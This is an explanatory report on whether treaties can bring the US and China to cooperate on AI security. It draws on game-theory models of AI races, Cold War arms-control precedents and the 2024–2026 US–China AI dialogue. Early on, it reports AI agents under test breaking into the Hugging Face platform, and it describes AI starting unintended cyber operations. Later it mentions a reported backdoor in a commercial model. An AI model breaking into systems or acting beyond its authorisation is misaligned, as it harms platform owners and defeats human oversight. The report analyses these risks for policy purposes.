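# Whether international agreements can bring rival states to cooperate on AI security

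## Why rivals may not cooperate on AI security, and what an agreement can change

AI security is protection against serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) through misuse, theft of AI models, attacks that AI carries out or makes easier, and loss of human control over AI systems. Any government can work on these problems at home, but companies in the United States and China, whose governments are rivals, build most frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). International agreements on AI security are meant to make it worthwhile for rival states to restrain themselves or help each other, even though no higher authority can compel them.

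Harms from AI cross borders easily. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download and run, and American companies use them, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Safeguards that Washington imposes on American developers therefore do not cover every model used in America. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also act on foreign computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also describes how an AI system could give a false warning or start a cyber operation that nobody intended,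 and how the other government, with little time or information, could mistake it for an attack.

So both states have reasons to want an agreement. Whether either would join one, or keep it, is another matter.

### Joining an agreement and keeping it

Participation means joining an agreement and compliance means doing what it requires, so the first is not always evidence of the second. In November 2023 China, the United States and more than two dozen other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. It placed no new requirements on them (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*), so there was nothing to comply with. Chinese officials had also publicly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing gave China a part in it whatever Beijing thought of the risks. Complying with a binding limit on frontier AI would be much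 harder. A state might prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint while developing what it liked. Or it might join and then defect, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage.

Rival states can face a "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. Each state arms for its own protection, which alarms the others and leaves everyone less secure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises the argument that this dilemma can persist even when all the states prefer peace, because without a world government none can credibly commit to restraint. To last under these conditions, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members do better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating.

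An agreement can change a state's choice by rewarding it for joining, penalising it for staying out or cheating, reassuring it about its rival, or giving everyone a common standard.

A reward for cooperating can be money, technology or a say in the rules. Sheehan recalls that the United States shared devices for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, reasoning that a state is safer when its adversary has them too. No comparable device existed for AI when he wrote.

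*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Washington should be ready to threaten China with the penalty of "throttling" (holding it back), and to give up throttling in return for a mutual agreement to slow AI development. Salib assumes that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the threat is meant to bring China into a mutual deal and cannot make a lopsided one acceptable.

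Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for a state only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would provide that confidence without requiring trust. These measures would rely heavily on verification, the means by which parties check that others comply.

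A common standard matters most when states already want roughly the same thing and need to do it the same way. The areas Xiao suggests for common standards include testing models, reporting incidents and classifying risks.

Which of these tools an agreement needs depends on the problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on game theory, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt (a form of trust game) and standard-setting to pure coordination games. A standard needs little enforcement once everyone uses it, but an agreement to limit a race needs more because each side can gain by breaking it, whatever the other does.

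### An illustration: two equal states

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally capable states each choose whether to pause the development of very advanced AI or race for it. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each. If at least one state races, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, while a state that races alone has a 90 percent chance.

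A lone racer thus has a 0.85 chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of winning. Its expected value is 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.15C, where 0.15C accounts for the risk of catastrophe. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | Pause | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.615 | 0.315 |
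| Race | Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| Pause | Race | 0.085 − 0.15C | −0.065 | −0.365 |

Suppose C is 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.615 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If the rival races, it gets 0.275 by racing and −0.065 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 0.275 when they could have had 0.5 by pausing.

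The gain from cheating on a mutual pause is 0.115. If a cheating state has an even chance of getting caught, any penalty above 0.23 outweighs that gain. Forfeiting benefits when caught has the same effect as a penalty. Harsher punishment cannot easily make up for poor verification, because with a one-in-ten chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 1.15, which is more than the whole value of winning.

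An expected penalty of 0.115 is enough to remove a state's reason to race against a rival that pauses. It is too small to remove the reason to race against a rival that races, because the advantage of racing is then 0.34. The penalty therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race otherwise.

When C is 3, the states are in a trust game from the start. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and only 0.315 by racing, so neither gains by cheating. Both may still race out of fear that the other will. With these payoffs, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than about 65 percent likely to pause. An agreement in this case has to give each state confidence that the other will pause, and punishment is secondary.

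The switch from one game to the other comes at a C of about 1.8. Much of the disagreement over whether states can cooperate on AI is about whether they are above or below some such threshold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts them firmly in the prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down alone for safety's sake becomes less secure, and each cuts safety to the lowest level it can tolerate. That conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for catastrophe, because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control as a prospective one. A government that expected loss of control within a few years would have little reason to accept the formula.

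### A model in which pausing can pay

The most direct attempt to put catastrophe back in comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Their subject is a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work (since autumn 2026 the US administration has also used the name for AI in general). Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or to race, and four quantities decide what is rational:

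- the capability gap, Δ, between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the gains) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, about whether and when anyone can build it.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where 0.15 is the safety it gives up. Write s for a state's safety level, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The expected payoff to state i against state j is then

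P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the risk of catastrophe depends only on whether the winner paused, whereas in the illustration above any race endangers everyone equally. A state that pauses and still wins creates no risk for anyone, so pausing can make sense even against a rival that races. Pausing also doesn't mean giving up the race, because if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins safely.

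Four situations are possible. In "safe harmony", both states pause because a catastrophe would be too harmful. In "preemption", both race, and that is the only stable result. "Trust" has two stable results, mutual pause and mutual race, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

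The table gives a sense of scale by applying the published formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). The rivals are equal in the first case. In the second, one has a lead that gives it an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal states | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below about 1.6 | C below about 1.4 |
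| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

The rivalries in the two columns need different agreements. Between equals, reassurance would be enough across a wide band of values. With a clear frontrunner that band disappears, and for some values the laggard would race even if it were certain of the leader's restraint. Only a reward or a penalty aimed at the laggard would change its decision. Making victory less decisive also helps. If W is lowered to 0.7 between equals, racing is the sole stable result only when C is below about 0.8. This is one argument for benefit sharing, which means giving other states access to a technology or its gains in return for joining or complying. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has a similar effect, since neither side can then be confident that racing would succeed.

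In the formal model, the cost C is objective and the same for both players. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments act on what they perceive, and they argue that the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, an American executive order of October 2023 that required developers to share safety test results, and the Bletchley summit. Nearly all of this evidence is American or British, and other American evidence points the other way. President Trump said repeatedly in 2026 that regulation would help China overtake the United States, according to ABC News.

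The argument depends just as much on evidence from China, which is mixed but gives it some support. Sheehan points to a Communist Party decision of July 2024 that called for a system of AI safety oversight and listed it alongside food safety, biosafety and disaster relief. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development, China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering. But in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that the wider technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, and that some of its influential members were interested in one.

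Two states may race because they judge the danger differently. In the illustration, if one state puts C at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the second races whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, races too. An agreement could change the outcome just by giving both governments the same evidence about the danger, but only if that evidence were alarming.

### One mind per state, one number for the risk

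Both calculations treat a state as a single player with a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that elections can reward an American president for short-term choices a country would not make for itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the field by 2030, and describes how technology and defence companies took up the theme. On that account, the rivalry exists partly because groups within each country promote it for their own benefit, so changing the payoffs between states would not by itself end it. Xiao identifies a more practical split, an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier risks but governments have the power to make agreements about them. A government that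 signs an agreement may therefore be unable to tell whether its own companies are complying.

The 15 percent risk is a rough figure that Roussel and colleagues chose to fall between the results of several surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and an earlier survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. The figure chosen affects how large C must be to remove the temptation to cheat on a mutual pause. In the illustration, C must exceed 1.8 with a 15 percent risk, 7.1 with a 5 percent risk, and 0.4 with a 30 percent risk.

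The risk is also unlikely to stay fixed while the race goes on. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competitors that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable competitor stays within what safety research can handle. The further it goes beyond that point, the higher the chance of disaster per unit of time. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. The trust game therefore reappears in the middle range, even though the competitors can keep revising their choices. The prospect that cheating will set off a race later helps sustain restraint now.

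Two of their results are less encouraging for agreements. Systems that have already outpaced safety research continue to create risk during a pause, so pausing does not bring immediate safety, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' work it does. And if a competitor can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The players in this model are profit-making firms. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might extend to the United States and China, but a state that feared conquest more than lost revenue would weigh its options differently. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the growth of computing power to examine how long a pause could last.

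### Political, legal and linguistic divides

In the models, each state knows what the other has promised and can interpret what it sees. Either assumption could be wrong for Washington and Beijing.

Rivals that mistrust each other read safety proposals as attempts to gain an advantage. Amodei's essay called for both a slowdown and tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese state media called it a Cold War script. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the official pushback overwhelmingly concerned what he said about China and barely touched the slowdown. In the preceding months, according to Xiao, Washington had accused Chinese firms of copying capabilities from American models and floated sanctions, a Chinese government database had reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned the model internally. Secrecy makes mistrust a worse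 problem for AI than it might be in other fields. A close inspection of a rival's models and data centres could reveal what the rival most wants to protect from theft, so the state with the most to hide will resist verification hardest, even if it is complying.

China and the United States regulate AI for different purposes. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and meet its standards. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the standards that took effect in November 2025 require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. The United States has no federal filing requirement of this kind, and American companies can challenge their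 government's rules in independent courts. If a treaty required companies to test models before release, China would apply the rule through a regulator that also polices political speech, while the United States would need Congress to pass new legislation.

The China Media Project concludes that talk of a Chinese and Western consensus on AI safety is partly imagined. That is a fair reading of the filing standards, but a less persuasive account of everything Chinese institutions mean by AI safety. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examine a framework from China's most influential AI standards body that covers abuse of open-source models and loss of control as well as the usual concern with information content. An agreement could cover open-source abuse and loss of control but leave out information content, provided the text kept them separate.

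Safety and security are hard to keep apart in Chinese, which uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Sheehan explains that the word can refer to catastrophic accidents, a model's cybersecurity or control of politically sensitive content, and that readers can tell which only from context. A promise to cooperate on "AI *anquan*" could therefore commit the two sides to different things, even if neither lied.

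Brookings (2025) reports that a lack of shared definitions limited how well American and Chinese experts understood each other in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held since 2019. Each team therefore wrote a glossary, and they compared the two. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines "loss of control" as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) has a similar core definition, but its entry also includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists, which an American reader would call misuse. A duty to report every loss of control would thus cover more under the Chinese glossary than under the American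 one.

Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets rules for such cases. States often make a treaty authentic in several languages, so that each version counts as the treaty itself rather than a translation. All authentic versions have equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails. Readers presume that the terms mean the same in every version. If a comparison reveals a difference that the ordinary methods of interpretation cannot remove, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention is authentic in five languages, including Chinese. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

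The rule helps only when the parties share a purpose that an interpreter can appeal to, and it does not stop a government from preferring its own version. In December 1978, American officials worked entirely from the English text when they negotiated the communiqué that established diplomatic relations with Beijing. The English text said that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. Weeks later, White House aide Oksenberg (1979) reported in *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* that the Chinese version translated the word differently from the 1972 communiqué. The earlier term, *renshi dao*, suggests awareness of a position. *China-US recognition* notes that the new term, *chengren*, comes close to "recognise". The American side had set out to avoid that word.

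## The Moscow–Washington hotline and accident agreements

In October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy with a possible way out of the crisis. His letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time on 26 October. Translating it, sending it to the State Department and delivering it to the White House took more than eleven hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Moscow broadcast a further offer by radio the next day because Khrushchev feared an invasion of Cuba and did not want to wait for translators and telegraph clerks. Radio was faster, but it made the terms public while the two governments were still bargaining.

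Both governments had proposed better communications between their leaders before the Cuban missile crisis. The State Department's account, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, traces an American proposal to April 1962 and a Soviet one to July, but the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for complete disarmament, and Moscow would not consider it separately. In December, after the crisis, Washington suggested adopting such measures one at a time. The two governments signed a memorandum setting up the hotline on 20 June 1963. The crisis seems to have made both sides willing to agree on a small measure without waiting for broader disarmament.

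### How the line worked

The hotline carried text rather than voice, over a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government gave the other four sets of telegraph equipment, free of charge, to print its messages. Each also made the coding tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them to the other through its embassy. This let them write to each other in secret without exposing the codes that protected their military traffic.

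On a voice call, leaders would have had to rely on interpreters working at speed, and might have reacted to a tone of voice or a hasty phrase before any adviser could consider it. Text gives both governments the same record and some time to think. Writing in one's own language also lets the sender control the exact words, and the receiver's translators can check the original if a phrase looks odd. The original is the only text on the hotline, so there cannot be two official versions that differ, as there were with the 1978 communiqué with Beijing.

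Operators test the hotline every hour, often by sending passages from literature. The tests reveal a broken circuit before anyone needs the line, and they make messages so routine that a new one is not alarming in itself.

According to the State Department's account, Washington used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to prevent Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again in the war of 1973. The two governments kept paying to improve it, adding satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement and later fax machines, which could send maps and charts, as the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) describes. This is decent evidence that both governments valued the line, but it doesn't show that the line prevented a war, since nobody can say what would have happened without it.

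### Warnings of accidents and missile launches

The 1963 memorandum set up the hotline but didn't oblige anyone to use it. In September 1971 the two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which required each to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. The same applied if either country's warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each also had to announce in advance any test launch of a missile that would fly beyond its territory towards the other country.

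A state whose missile has gone astray badly wants its rival to know that no attack is under way, so the duty to report is close to self-enforcing, even though it means admitting a dangerous failure to an enemy. The incentive is much weaker for an accident the rival would never detect, and the agreement did not cover those. Many AI incidents would be of this second kind, since a foreign government cannot observe a company's servers the way it can track a missile on radar.

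In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The hotline serves heads of government in an emergency, whereas staff at the centres exchange routine notices around the clock. They began with the missile launch notices required by earlier agreements, and later treaties added many more. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The messages follow fixed formats, with a set place for each piece of information, so the receiving officer has very little prose to interpret.

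A state that announces a missile launch lets its rival know when to switch on its sensors, which is a real disadvantage. In return, it can test the missile without setting off an alarm, and it receives the same warnings from the other side. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in February 2023, it stopped the treaty's data exchanges, which mainly informed Washington, but said it would keep sending the launch notices required by the 1988 agreement, which also protected Russia.

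### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other for much of the 1960s. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making repeated close passes over the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks that year, but Moscow did not accept until late 1970.

*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) attributes the Soviet change of mind mainly to fear of escalation. The Soviet navy had grown into a global force, with more than 200 ships in a single exercise in 1970, and a clash between two ships could now draw in the fleets around them. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders doubted some young commanders' ability to handle a ship. The Soviet Union had also begun sending intelligence ships to the American coasts, where they were as vulnerable to harassment as American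 ones were near Soviet waters. Relations between the two governments were improving as well. The agreement would also give the Soviet navy a formal relationship with its American counterpart, which no other branch of the Soviet armed forces had, and this helped it compete for funding at home.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 requires ships to keep clear of each other and not to hinder a carrier that is launching aircraft. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists further prohibitions, including simulated attacks and shining lights onto another ship's bridge. Crews who share no language communicate by code. *Incidents at Sea* (Federation of American Scientists, 2009) gives examples from the navies' signal table, such as "UY2" for a ship preparing missile exercises and "ZL3" for a signal that was received but not understood.

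Each side normally has to give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A navy benefits from giving notice of a missile exercise because others stay clear of the area, and from reporting an incident because the report reaches professionals who can change what their crews do. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes John Lehman, the American navy secretary, as saying in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped practices his officers objected to. The Americans in turn had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Verification was easy because both navies were present at every incident, so neither needed inspectors like those who visit nuclear plants.

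The agreement is usually credited with cutting incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years, a figure Pedrozo takes from an earlier article by a retired American admiral. He adds that almost 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war without a serious incident. Both facts are encouraging, but incidents had also dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before the agreement, and then risen again in 1970. Redden and Saunders attribute that earlier drop partly to American expressions of concern, and some of the later fall may likewise have come from better relations. The strongest evidence for the agreement is probably that other countries wanted one too. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO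 member states and the Soviet Union*.

The main weakness of the Incidents at Sea agreement is that it sets no fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. Moscow wanted them, but Washington insisted on general rules of good conduct and prevailed by promising to return to the question. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* explains that the question was still open 45 years later. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. A fixed distance would have made it easier to show a violation, but the two governments might never have signed an agreement that contained one.

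### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer and gave Soviet leaders more control over their own commanders. The United States could share the idea without handing over its hardware, and did so in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech.

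Similar help to China and Pakistan stalled. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the difference largely to the contact American experts had built up with Soviet specialists but not with Chinese or Pakistani ones. American officials also worried that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. The New York Times reported in 2007 that officials had feared teaching either country too much about American weapon design, and that Pakistan suspected American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch".

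With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much contact between experts mattered. Sharing with the Soviet Union was also less risky because it already had a large arsenal and could learn little from a description of a nuclear weapon lock. RAND finds that sharing in AI could also teach a rival too much, because a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to do so. It suggests that cooperation with China start with incident reporting and risk management, which reveal less about how to build a capable model.

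### The five-power glossary

China took a more active part in defining nuclear terms. In 2008 a joint committee of American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 terms, which the National Academies credit with leading to an official version. In 2011 the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) set up a working group, which China coordinated. The group published the first edition of its glossary in 2015 and the second in 2022.

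The *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (P5 Working Group, 2022) gives each definition in English, Chinese, French and Russian. It has no legal status and commits nobody to a position in any negotiation, so the five governments risked little by taking part. Its chapter on nuclear safety and security avoids the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either, by keeping that word for safety and using *anbao* for security. Negotiators on AI could make a similar distinction if they agreed on what each word covered.

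*Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) reports that some states without nuclear weapons complained that the first edition borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and lacked vocabulary for disarmament. Officials from the five powers replied that the point was to accept definitions together, even if somebody else had written them. A more serious objection concerns the terms they had not agreed on. The Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin pointed out that the first edition omitted terms such as "deterrence", "arms race" and "threat", according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016). In Li's account, Americans see a threat where an actor has both the ability and the intent to harm them, while China treats any potentially dangerous situation as a security challenge, whatever the intent. The two countries agreed most easily on terms that had little to do with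 why they feared each other, such as "detonator", which the second edition defines.

### Calls that went unanswered

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American officials spent hours telephoning Chinese counterparts who did not answer. The two defence ministries had no direct line until 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with China's defence minister. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

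Better equipment had therefore made no difference. The two countries also already had rules in 2001, having signed an agreement on consultations about safety at sea in 1998, although it was vaguer than the Soviet one. Redden and Saunders argue that China deliberately made American surveillance near its coast riskier because it regarded the surveillance as illegitimate and thought an incident was unlikely to grow into a war. A hotline that reliably calms incidents weakens the pressure such a government can put on the other side. In 2012 they thought China's calculation might change over the next 10 to 15 years as its navy and its interests abroad grew, but its refusal in 2023 suggests that the calculation had not changed enough.

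In the Soviet case, too, willingness came before the channel. Moscow turned down talks on incidents at sea until its own ships were at risk. According to an Air University review of Winkler's history, the navies cooperated partly because of the tension between their countries. But once the channel existed, it made talks harder to stop. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the agreement's annual review. Winkler writes that a Pentagon legal adviser objected that Moscow could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the lavish entertainment. Its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had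 not invaded Afghanistan.

A government can choose not to answer a hotline during a crisis. If it skips a scheduled meeting or fails to send a routine notice, its officials have to defend that choice at home and abroad. This difference matters for the US–China incident line on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for the line in September 2026. If it carries messages only in emergencies, Beijing or Washington could ignore it as easily as China declined Austin's call.

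## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

The incident line that American officials announced in September 2026 is part of a wider dialogue on AI between the United States and China. The two governments first held official talks on AI in 2024, dropped them when the American administration changed, and resumed them in 2026. Neither has accepted a limit on how it develops AI. They have kept to easier matters, such as stating principles and promising to warn each other of serious incidents.

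### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and four bodies that deal with technology or the economy, including the internet regulator.

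According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials, and because of this mismatch the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both sides, because diplomats and White House staff ran the talks and technical expertise was scarce. The two accounts disagree about how much technical expertise the Americans brought, and the list of Chinese agencies doesn't look purely political.

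The two governments' different aims for the talks may have mattered more than who attended. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as one way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. On this reading, a Chinese official who raised trade in Geneva would have seemed off topic to Washington but not to Beijing.

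In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made this restraint conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and each had its own reasons to follow it. The statement hardly needs verification, because neither leader would gain much by acting against it. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on something that required sacrifice.

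*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judged the results of the talks modest. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration. According to Asia Society, the main reason was that no institution with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models ran it.

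### The talks resume

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company withheld the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to strengthen their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. These events gave Beijing a reason to want information about American models, and Washington a reason to worry about criminals or terrorists getting similar ones.

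Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, according to Asia Society, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

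On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier for economic affairs, He Lifeng, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent then declared the dialogue established, said the next meeting might follow in two months, and disclosed an American proposal for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on another model's output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless but still sent He Lifeng to New York.

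The leaders sounded further apart than their negotiators. Before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the meeting, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. The two governments still announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel on 26 September. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

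### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main reported result concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

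Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. "Any" military decision would include a drone's choice of target, whereas "major" actions might include only the order to start an operation. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, mentions no military agreement. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it.

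If the agreement exists, it is harder to keep than the one on nuclear weapons. A leader has no obvious reason to hand a nuclear decision to software, but commanders could gain from letting software run air defences or swarms of drones, because it reacts faster than people. The other side would also struggle to tell whether a human had approved an attack or merely watched it. The pressure to automate would be greatest in a war, when inspection is impossible.

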